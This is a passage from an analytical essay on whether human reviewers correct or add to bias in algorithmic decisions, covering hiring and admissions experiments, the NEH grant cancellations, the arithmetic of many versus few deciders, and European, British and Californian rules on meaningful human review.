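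Telling reviewers to look harder at doubtful cases may not be enough. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a loan model that flags its uncertain predictions for a human lender to examine. The lender might approve an applicant whom the model rated badly because it had little data on similar people, but might also reject someone the model had tentatively approved. If such rejections fall mainly on a protected group, that group ends up worse off than if the model had decided alone. This argument is not based on a trial, but the Joint Research Centre's results make it plausible, because lenders' own preferences affected their choices whatever advice they received.

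### Copying a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory experiment at the University of Washington, found much stronger influence. The 528 people whose choices were analysed were American adults from an online panel, not necessarily recruiters. They chose candidates to interview for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper.

Each participant made four selections, choosing three of five men each time, with four minutes per selection. Two of the men were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one was plainly unqualified. The researchers included the unqualified man to disguise the purpose of the study and to catch inattentive participants. A careful participant therefore had to choose three of the four qualified men, two from one racial group and one from the other. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers used a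 separate panel's ratings to make the four qualified candidates about equally good. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, indicated race.

The researchers also made up the AI's recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied how often three real language models had favoured white candidates for these jobs, and also tested the opposite preference. For severe bias, the AI recommended candidates from only one of the two groups. All participants chose without AI in the first round, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order.

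| AI's advice | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured white men | Well-paid jobs: participants did | Low-paid jobs: AI favoured white men | Low-paid jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
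| Severe bias against white men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

The participants' figures are estimates of how often they chose more white men than others. Without AI or with neutral AI advice, they showed no clear racial preference. With biased advice, they shifted towards whichever group it favoured. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent.

Lead author Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". But the table does not show that people noticed the severe bias, because ordinary disagreement could explain most of their apparent resistance to it. If participants followed each recommendation 90 percent of the time regardless of bias, they would favour white men in 90 percent of choices under severe bias. Under moderate bias, they would do so in about 69 percent of choices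 for well-paid jobs, since their departures from the advice would partly cancel out. That is fairly close to the observed 75 percent.

Because the candidates being compared were equally qualified, only the advice could have produced such a large racial difference. But equal qualifications also removed the usual reason to override the AI, which is that it has passed over a much better candidate. The advice was also a plain recommendation, and no real person would lose a job. The data are further weakened because the researchers had to discard about a third of the selections, some because participants chose the unqualified man and others because of a mistake in the simulated advice.

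Taking an implicit association test before picking candidates seemed to reduce participants' bias. The test measured how strongly they associated race with social status by timing how quickly they sorted words and pictures. Some participants, chosen at random, took the test first, and the rest took it after choosing. The University of Washington reported that bias was 13 percent lower when the test came first.

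The evidence for that figure is limited. Participants who took the test first were about 13 percent more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, they were about 13 percent less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-paid jobs. The overall effect of the test on how people matched race to type of job was statistically significant, but none of the separate comparisons was. The effect also did not clearly depend on the AI's advice, so the test may have weakened people's own stereotypes without helping them resist a biased tool. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, which suggests that any benefit came from being reminded of bias.

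Current language models can treat matched candidates differently by race. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave paired résumés to fourteen mainstream models and found a racial gap larger than the 1.6 percentage points that an earlier field experiment measured within large American employers. They tested the models alone, so their audit cannot show how much of the gap would remain after human review. That question matters to companies such as Workday, which faces a discrimination class action in California over its screening software.

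### Two scores for the same student

A university can also treat applicants unequally by chance, if their prospects depend on which of two equally good models it happens to use. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this in an experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions round.

The university had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, while applications were rising. To help admissions officers decide which files to read first, it gave them a score from one to ten that predicted each applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two models using the same method and kinds of information, but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants.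 An applicant might get a six from one model and an eight from the other for reasons unrelated to their application.

The researchers chose at random which of the two models' scores to show officers, because it would have been unethical to give them a score known to be worse. When the two scores differed, about 4.4 percent of applicants were admitted if the officer saw the higher score and 4.0 percent if the officer saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (the standard error was 0.33). The difference did not grow consistently as the scores moved further apart, and the researchers found no clear effect among minority or first-generation applicants.

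This is good evidence against a large effect, because the applicants were real and the officers were doing their normal work. But the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about one percentage point when officers see the higher score. That would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter at a university that admits so few people.

The experiment also cannot show how officers used the score. They may have ignored it, or considered it but discounted small differences. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to be admitted, but this would happen even if nobody looked at the scores, because the models had learned to predict the university's past decisions. Both models may also have picked up the same historical biases from those decisions, and switching between them cannot reveal the effect of a bias they share.

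Officers had plenty of other information, including essays, recommendation letters and the applicant's background. The university presented the score as a rough guide, not a threshold, whereas Wilson and colleagues gave participants a direct recommendation and almost nothing to distinguish the candidates. Lee and colleagues also cite an estimate from a randomised trial at Georgia State University that student advisers plausibly used information outside the algorithm to choose about two-thirds of the students they helped. This evidence does not show that admissions officers would resist a tool that told them whom to admit.

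### Recruiters filling real vacancies

Evidence from a Danish recruitment agency is more favourable to human oversight than the laboratory results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list or search for themselves.

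The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of one means equal chances. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's highest-ranked candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the AI's list and 0.85 when they used it and then searched for more people. The AI may have learned its bias from recruiters' earlier decisions, made when they could still see candidates' names and photographs.

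These ratios do not measure discrimination against equally qualified women, because the comparison includes everyone in the database, regardless of occupation. A month with many vacancies for electricians could lower the ratio even if recruiters treated all qualified candidates alike. Recruiters also chose when to use the AI, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect differences between the jobs.

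A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. When recruiters used the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, but the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for more diverse shortlists. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters could only have guessed who was a woman from other details. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw each applicant's gender beside the grades. Oversight may have worked better at Jobindex because recruiters had less opportunity to act on a gender preference, but nobody has tested that explanation.

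The time recruiters spend on each vacancy may also matter. Jobindex tells them to spend less when they are busy, and the researchers think this explains some of the monthly variation in the ratios. Women were better represented among the people recruiters contacted than among those whose CVs they only viewed. This is consistent with careful reading helping women, but the study did not vary how much time recruiters had.

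*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an American field experiment that advertised real technology jobs. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored 1,019 interviews without seeing each other's scores. Shortlists based on the AI's scores contained over 10 percentage points more women and over seven points more people from underrepresented minorities than the recruiters' shortlists.

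The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their rating of an applicant's first answer influenced their ratings of the others. The AI's scores generally predicted applicants' employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, but those outcomes depend partly on other employers, who may also be biased. The experiment also does not show what recruiters would have decided if they had seen the AI's scores first. Another drawback of the recorded format was that women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete an interview without a live interviewer.

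An AI can affect hiring without recommending anyone, by changing the evidence that human recruiters judge. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, alongside a standardised test, and made every hiring decision. Interviews by the AI led to 12 percent more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast.

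## When few people decide and when many do

The hiring experiments tested reviewers one at a time. Whether an organisation as a whole treats groups unequally also depends on how many people have discretion and whether they decide separately. Two officials chose which humanities grants to cancel, while 62 judges set bail in the mid-Atlantic study. There is a reasonable argument that having so few decision-makers was part of the problem in the grants case.

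### The case against concentration

When one person decides every case, that person's leaning affects all of them. Fox put the same question to ChatGPT about 1,162 grants, so a flaw in the question affected every grant. According to McMahon's ruling against the cancellations, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the grants ChatGPT flagged included a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish writings, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a history of American women in Paris. An official with a narrower idea of DEI might have kept all three, but no such official was deciding these cases.

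Also, when one person decides every case, no one else's errors offset theirs. If sixty officials had divided up the grants, some would have read "DEI" broadly and others narrowly, and their mistakes would have partly cancelled out in the total.

Finally, fewer colleagues can object. Several groups of people review an NEH application, but hardly anybody had a chance to question the cancellations. Lawyers later showed McDonald, the acting chair, some of ChatGPT's explanations, and he agreed that several did not support the label. One grant was for digitising flap books, which have paper flaps that readers lift. ChatGPT had described this as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant.

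The number of colleagues matters less than whether they can block a decision. The NEH had plenty of expert staff, and McDonald objected, but nobody at the agency had the power to stop it. In Allegheny County, a single supervisor can stop a screener from closing a high-scoring report.

The argument also assumes that the lone decider is chosen at random, but senior DOGE officials recruited Fox and Cavanaugh, and Cavanaugh described their team's purpose as cutting spending at "useless small agencies". Someone who wants a particular result can more easily recruit two people who share that aim than sixty.

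### How gaps average out

The point about offsetting errors has a simple mathematical form. Let a decider's gap be the number of percentage points by which their rate of adverse decisions for group B exceeds their rate for group A. Write it as

gap = *m* + *d*

where *m* is the part all deciders have in common and *d* is the individual part. Across deciders, *d* averages zero and has standard deviation *s*. If *N* deciders have equal caseloads, the gap for the whole organisation is *m* plus the average of their individual parts. When those parts are independent, their average has a standard deviation of *s*/√*N*, so quadrupling the number of deciders halves the spread.

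Suppose *m* is 2 points and *s* is 8, and the individual parts follow a bell curve.

| Independent deciders | Average gap | Spread (standard deviation) | Chance of a gap above 10 points | Chance of any gap against group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 16% | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 69% |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 0.003% | 84% |
| 64 | 2 | 1 | practically zero | 98% |

Concentrating the decisions in fewer people makes a large gap in either direction more likely, but it does not make people more biased, and the average gap is the same in every row. A lone decider has a 40 percent chance of favouring group B. Spreading the decisions over 64 people removes almost all the risk of a large gap but makes a small gap against group B nearly certain, because the shared 2 points remain.

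Dutch student grants show how officials can share a bias. Until the 1980s, officials awarded the grants with few rules to follow. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that informal codes in the organisation led officials to give women smaller grants, on the assumption that women could sew their own clothes. Hiring more officials who followed the same codes would not have corrected this. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a head of department who saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. That looks more like an individual bias, which other officials' biases might offset.

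Deciders with opposite leanings would offset each other only in the totals. Among the 64 deciders in the table, about ten would have a personal gap above 10 points, and group B members who came before them would fare as badly as under a single decider with the same leaning. Other group B members would come before deciders who favoured them. The organisation's overall gap would be about 2 points, and nobody looking only at that figure would have a reason to examine the ten.

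### When 64 people count as four

The arithmetic depends on the deciders being independent. Suppose that a share *c* of the variance in their individual parts (the variance is the square of the standard deviation) comes from something they all have in common. The spread of the overall gap is then

*s* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*)

If *c* is a quarter, the spread for 64 deciders is 4.1 points instead of 1 point, and the chance of a gap above 10 points is about 2.5 percent. Four independent deciders would have about the same spread. Adding more people barely reduces the spread, which can never fall below 4 points. If everything is shared, the spread for 64 people is the same as for one person.

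ICE comes close to the case where few people decide. Its officers work in many offices, but they consult one tool and answer to one chain of command. Hausman found that releases fell by half after a single software update. Officers can also shift their decisions in the same direction without any instruction, and the rise in overrides that Koulish and Calvo found before the 2016 election may be an example.

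Agencies that never consult each other may still depend on the same data. The Dutch tax authority's computers settle about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. The income figures they establish go into a national database, which other agencies use to decide who qualifies for means-tested benefits. If a figure is wrong, all those agencies start from the same error.

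A shared tool does not always have this effect. Lee and colleagues found that admissions officers' decisions hardly changed with the score they saw, probably because the officers had so much other information. Sixty-four people using one tool can still decide almost independently if each has good information of their own and is free to use it.

### The people who design the system

Automation can reduce the number of people who decide without anyone intending it. Bovens and Zouridis follow Dutch student finance through three stages. At first, officials judged each student's case. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. Traffic fines changed similarly. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver could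 let the driver off with a warning, but now a camera records the number plate and a computer issues a fixed fine.

Bovens and Zouridis see a gain for fairness in this. The decision no longer depends on the biases of the official handling the file, or on whether that official saw the applicant arrive by car. But before a law can run on a computer, somebody has to settle what its vague terms mean, and the designers and legal staff who do so make policy for every applicant at once. In the terms used above, their choices become part of *m*. Bovens and Zouridis ask, "Who checks the developers and their systems?"

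The question has become harder to answer since 2002. Zouridis and colleagues report that small teams of engineers now propose a steady stream of minor changes, and that these engineers' discretion seems to have grown. Data analysts, a newer profession, have ample freedom in how they work out which cases count as risky. Using citizenship as an indicator in the Dutch childcare benefit model was one such choice.

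Other researchers doubt that discretion moves to the designers. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff in such organisations still had room to interpret and choose, but that the computer system concealed it. Lee and colleagues mention a similar finding by Brayne and Christin, who observed a police department and a criminal court. The Virginia officer who went back over a defendant's answers to change the recommendation fits this account. Counting only the designers can therefore understate how many people decide.

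### One vendor and 156 employers

Hiring software allows a large-scale test of these ideas. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the relevant job from random people in its database. The models recommended against 42 percent of applications. The researchers treat that as a rejection because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average, too many for managers to read them all.

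American regulators look more closely at a hiring procedure if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all the applications, the vendor passes this test, because its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier paper by the company's researchers had reported the same result.

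But nobody applies to all the positions at once. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 percent failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3 percent for Asian applicants. The failing positions drew 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. If the models at these positions had recommended each group as often as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. The pooled figure hid the bad positions by averaging them with the good ones, just as an average over 64 officials hides the worst ten. About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, so the true numbers are probably higher.

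The researchers also found that 10 percent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 percent of those who applied to ten. As a rough benchmark, if every decision were independent and had a 42 percent chance of going against the applicant, the figures would be about 3 percent and less than 0.02 percent. The researchers' own benchmark, which uses the actual rejection rates of the positions concerned, is also lower than the observed rates. Part of the reason is that the company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone in later applications.

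For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to about as often as would be expected if the employers had decided independently. They take the contrast as a sign that using a single vendor links the outcomes.

The comparison is weak because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to keep rejecting the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and a poor candidate would fail repeatedly even with 108 separate interviewers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality. Their data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of the clustering comes from the shared vendor.

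The clustering was partial. The researchers had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. But applicants would need to try about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

### Is a bad rule worse when everybody uses it?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, had already considered why such clustering might matter. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this arbitrary rule does not wrong the applicants it excludes, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. If a manager rejects somebody because of race, they argue, the applicant is wronged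 by the discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

Creel and Hellman think the position changes when many employers adopt the same rule, because the same people then lose access to a large part of the job market. Shutting people out of something so important requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. A rule that picks good workers has some justification, but it may not be enough if the exclusion is severe. The harm can fall on people who belong to no protected group, and it can persist even if the algorithm passes every statistical test of fairness between groups. Creel and Hellman would therefore rather spread errors across different people than let them fall on the same ones, for example by choosing at random between equally good models.

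It is doubtful how far this applies to the public cases. Creel and Hellman write about employers and lenders who are free to choose their own criteria. A bail judge or benefits officer has to apply criteria set by law, so an arbitrary decision can wrong someone even if it happens only once.

Spreading errors also helps people only if they can try again. Someone who applies to twenty employers benefits if each has different blind spots, because one may see what the others missed. But a defendant gets only one judge, so if the 62 judges have different blind spots, the result depends on which judge is assigned, and nothing makes up for an unlucky assignment. Variety among deciders is therefore much more valuable in hiring than in bail or child protection.

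### What spreading decisions hides

Discrimination by many people is also harder to challenge in court. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million current and former female employees of Walmart sue together as a class. Scalia, in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*, explains that the women accused local supervisors of using their discretion over pay and promotion to discriminate. Bloomberg Law's *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* quotes the majority's answer that leaving such decisions to local supervisors was "just the opposite of a uniform employment practice". McMahon, by contrast, could give relief to all the NEH grantees together because two men had treated them alike.

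Justice Ginsburg disagreed with the majority on this point. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Against Wal-Mart Employees Seeking Huge Class Action* reports that she observed that women held 70 percent of the hourly jobs in Walmart's stores but only 33 percent of management jobs. She wrote that giving supervisors wide discretion without formal standards was a known source of unequal effects. The arithmetic partly supports her, because individual leanings nearly cancel out over a very large number of supervisors, so a wide gap across all of them points to something they share. That could be prejudice, but it could also be, for example, a rule about relocating for a promotion or a difference in who applies.

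A central rule is easier to find and study. Hausman could measure the effect of ICE's update only because it reached every office on the same day. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants from one employer to the next because a single company held all the records.

Someone can also correct a central rule for everybody at once. In Dutch student finance, the administrative court rejected the way the system's designers had translated the rules on travel expenses, so the ruling concerned the system's logic rather than one clerk's mistake. An instruction from the top can improve many people's decisions too. Hausman cites Mummolo's study of the New York City police, which found that after the department began requiring more paperwork for each street stop, officers made fewer stops and found contraband in a larger share of their searches.

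These advantages depend on outsiders learning about the rule. The public learned of ICE's change and of the bias in the police software only after a year or more. Central corrections are also easy to reverse. For example, the police chiefs adopted a higher threshold but soon dropped it.

### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Who held discretion | How many | Stage | How bias entered | Who discovered it |
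|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grants | DOGE officials | Two | Criterion, prompt and final list | Keywords and a prompt that picked out projects about particular groups | Grantees' lawyers, through court-ordered discovery |
| ICE detention | Managers, then officers and supervisors | One agency's management; staff in every office | Scores and recommendations, then overrides | A default of detention that most staff already favoured; effects by nationality unknown | Reuters, then civil liberties lawyers and academics |
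| Police face searches | Police chiefs, then operators and investigators | One national council; staff in every force | Threshold, then checking of matches | More false matches for women and for Black and Asian people at low thresholds | A government-commissioned laboratory |
| Bail | Judges | 62 in the main study | Overrides | Uneven overrides, some of them linked to race | Academics, from court records |
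| Child abuse calls | Screeners and their supervisors | One county's screening staff | Decision to investigate | Higher scores for Black children, which overrides partly offset | Academics, with the county's data |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Model designers, managers and fraud officials | One division of the tax authority | Model inputs, choice of whom to check | Points for foreign citizenship; searches by nationality | The data protection regulator, after a tip |
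| Hiring, lending and admissions studies | Recruiters, lenders, officers and volunteers | From hundreds to over a thousand in the laboratory studies | Final choice | Reviewers' own preferences and copied advice | The researchers who ran the studies |

In four of the cases, a few people made a choice that applied to everyone, and investigators could identify it: a prompt, a software update, a threshold, an indicator for citizenship. The bail and child protection cases had no single choice like this. Finding a pattern there took statisticians years of work on tens of thousands of records, and they still disagree about parts of it. An individual defendant or parent could not have found it.

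## What the law requires of a human reviewer

People who lose a job, a loan or a benefit after a computer has scored them can usually turn to one of two kinds of law. One kind requires a person to take part in the decision, so a challenge depends on what that person did. The other, discrimination law, covers both human and automated decisions, and a court looks for disparate treatment or, in some places, disparate impact. An organisation can comply with one kind and break the other, because a reviewer who reads every file may still be prejudiced, and a system that runs unattended may treat all groups alike.

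### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

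Human involvement before a decision may therefore keep it outside Article 22, while human intervention afterwards, at the affected person's request, is a safeguard for a decision that a machine has already made. Organisations have a reason to prefer the first arrangement, because the word "solely" might let them avoid the rule by putting a clerk between the score and the outcome.

European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their 2018 guidelines. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) explain that under the guidelines a reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", and that anything less is a "token gesture". PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection, adds that the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has supplied.

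The EU's Court of Justice has built on this test. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders, it held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 22 then applies to the agency even though the lender makes the final decision. In an earlier case about screening air passengers' data, the Court required states to give the officers who review individual matches "clear and precise rules", partly to prevent discrimination. Of the European rulings on human review, this one comes closest to limiting the reviewer's own bias.

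In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human review was genuine. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said that its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud and that two members of a risk team then examined each case. Under internal protocols, those employees were to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

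Uber could not explain how the staff had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, although the process was a proper review on paper. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side, and it held that the software alone had made the decisions. Its finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner 2023) overturned the lower court's view.

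The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview is decent evidence that staff gave someone a chance to speak, but weaker evidence that they considered the answers, and it cannot show whether they would have believed a driver of a different background.

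### The fine for switching off drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. It handled the case, which began with a complaint from 171 French drivers, because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

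PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022 and that the regulator also faulted Uber for not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the practice. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber has appealed and told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews.

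This case was easier than the one in the Amsterdam court because the regulator had no reviewer's work to judge. Under the regulator's draft guidance of March 2025, which covers the harder cases, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case requires it.

A reviewer would also have needed to look beyond the ratings, because some passengers may mark drivers down for their accent or skin colour. A reviewer who only confirmed that a driver's average had fallen below the threshold would have passed on any such prejudice.

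Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft of the member states' position dropped the proposal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has adopted its own.

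### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 stops applying once a person has a real part in the decision, but the EU's AI Act still covers that situation. Hiring software, for example, may count as "high-risk" under the Act even if a manager formally makes the final choice, according to an analysis of the Uber fine in the National Law Review.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

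Article 14 also names automation bias. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This duty does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch the system's errors, and people who are aware of the tendency can still rely too heavily on the output.

Corrêa and colleagues list other gaps in the Act. The provider chooses the technical oversight measures but may know little about where and on whom the deployer will use the system, and the Act does not require the two to cooperate before use begins. The Act also relies on explanations to help overseers, but research suggests that people often don't examine an explanation and take it as a sign that the system is competent. An explanation can also raise their trust in a malfunctioning system.

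For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks catch more false matches. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly accept one false match in five. If they judge independently, both accept one in 25. If the second always agrees with the first, the pair accept one in five, the same as one reviewer alone. In British police searches, which EU law does not govern, the investigator sees a match that a trained operator has already approved.

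The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could therefore remove the second check for the arrests in which a wrong match does the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment adopted in June 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, policing, public benefits and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a European job applicant rejected by software must rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

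### What British employers thought they were doing

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, since 5 February 2026 organisations may make significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards, including a right to challenge the result. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

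The new law also defines the reviewer's role more clearly. Under Article 22A, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

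That guidance is part of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report that drew on talks with more than 30 employers. Many of them believed that their software only supported decisions by hiring managers, but the regulator concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards. Because the employers volunteered, the findings do not show how common the problem is across Britain, though employers with more to hide were presumably less likely to come forward.

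In one of the regulator's case studies, software labels each job candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The regulator treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. A manager may therefore make genuine decisions about only some of the applicants in a round.

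The obvious reason is time. One company in the report receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Reading each for six minutes would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Employers buy the software to avoid that work. The ICO says they must either give every candidate meaningful consideration at each stage, or accept that the software decides and provide the safeguards.

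The regulator does not treat a fixed question, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, as a decision, because the software only enforces a rule and does not assess anyone. It also does not count designing and configuring a scoring model as human involvement, because that work is finished before anyone applies. Designers may hold much of the discretion, as Bovens and Zouridis argued, but under this test their discretion counts as part of the automation.

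The ICO's *Key findings* report that many employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair or its results biased, though a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. Such reviews could detect bias in managers as well as in models if they cover the final decisions and not only the scores. According to Tech Times (2026), the regulator has written to 16 organisations that it thought were probably breaking the rules, and they have agreed to act on its recommendations. A statutory code on automated decisions is not due to take effect until 2027.

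### California and the duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, protects people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, it is the first state law in the US to require meaningful human oversight of certain AI-assisted employment decisions.

Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A human reviewer must evaluate the decision and corroborate it with other information, such as performance evaluations, personnel records and peer reviews. The employer must tell the worker that an automated system was used in the decision, and the worker may ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

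The Act also bars an employer from using a system if a human reviewer cannot independently verify its output. This could exclude more tools than the ban on automatic dismissal does. A reviewer can check a claim that a driver missed ten deliveries against the delivery records, but has no similar way to check a score that predicts who is likely to steal.

However, corroboration is weak when the other records come from the same source as the score. Suppose a supervisor has given a worker poor evaluations for years out of prejudice, and the software uses those evaluations to predict poor performance. A reviewer who compares the prediction with the evaluations will find that they agree.

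The four sets of rules ask for different things.

| Rule | Authority | Information | Time | Reviewer's own bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidelines | Power and competence to change the decision | All relevant data, including what the person adds | No minimum | Not addressed; the concern is bias from machines |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | Training and an understanding of the system's limits | No minimum | Automation bias only |
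| UK Article 22A, with ICO guidance | Power to alter the decision before it takes effect | The output, its basis and the person's own answers | No minimum, but every candidate needs real consideration | Only through checks on outcomes |
| California SB 947 | Duty to evaluate and corroborate the decision | Personnel records and an output the reviewer can verify | No minimum in the National Law Review's summary | No check in the summary |

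A regulator can infer haste from the number of cases a reviewer handles, so the lack of a minimum review time matters less than the omission shown in the last column. These rules mostly treat the machine as the source of bias and the person as the remedy. The Dutch officials who pulled up the records of 6,047 Ghanaian parents had authority and information, and nothing suggests they were short of time. A human also made the final choice in the NEH case, where the ruling depended on who had the power to cancel grants and what criterion they used.

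### Judging the result

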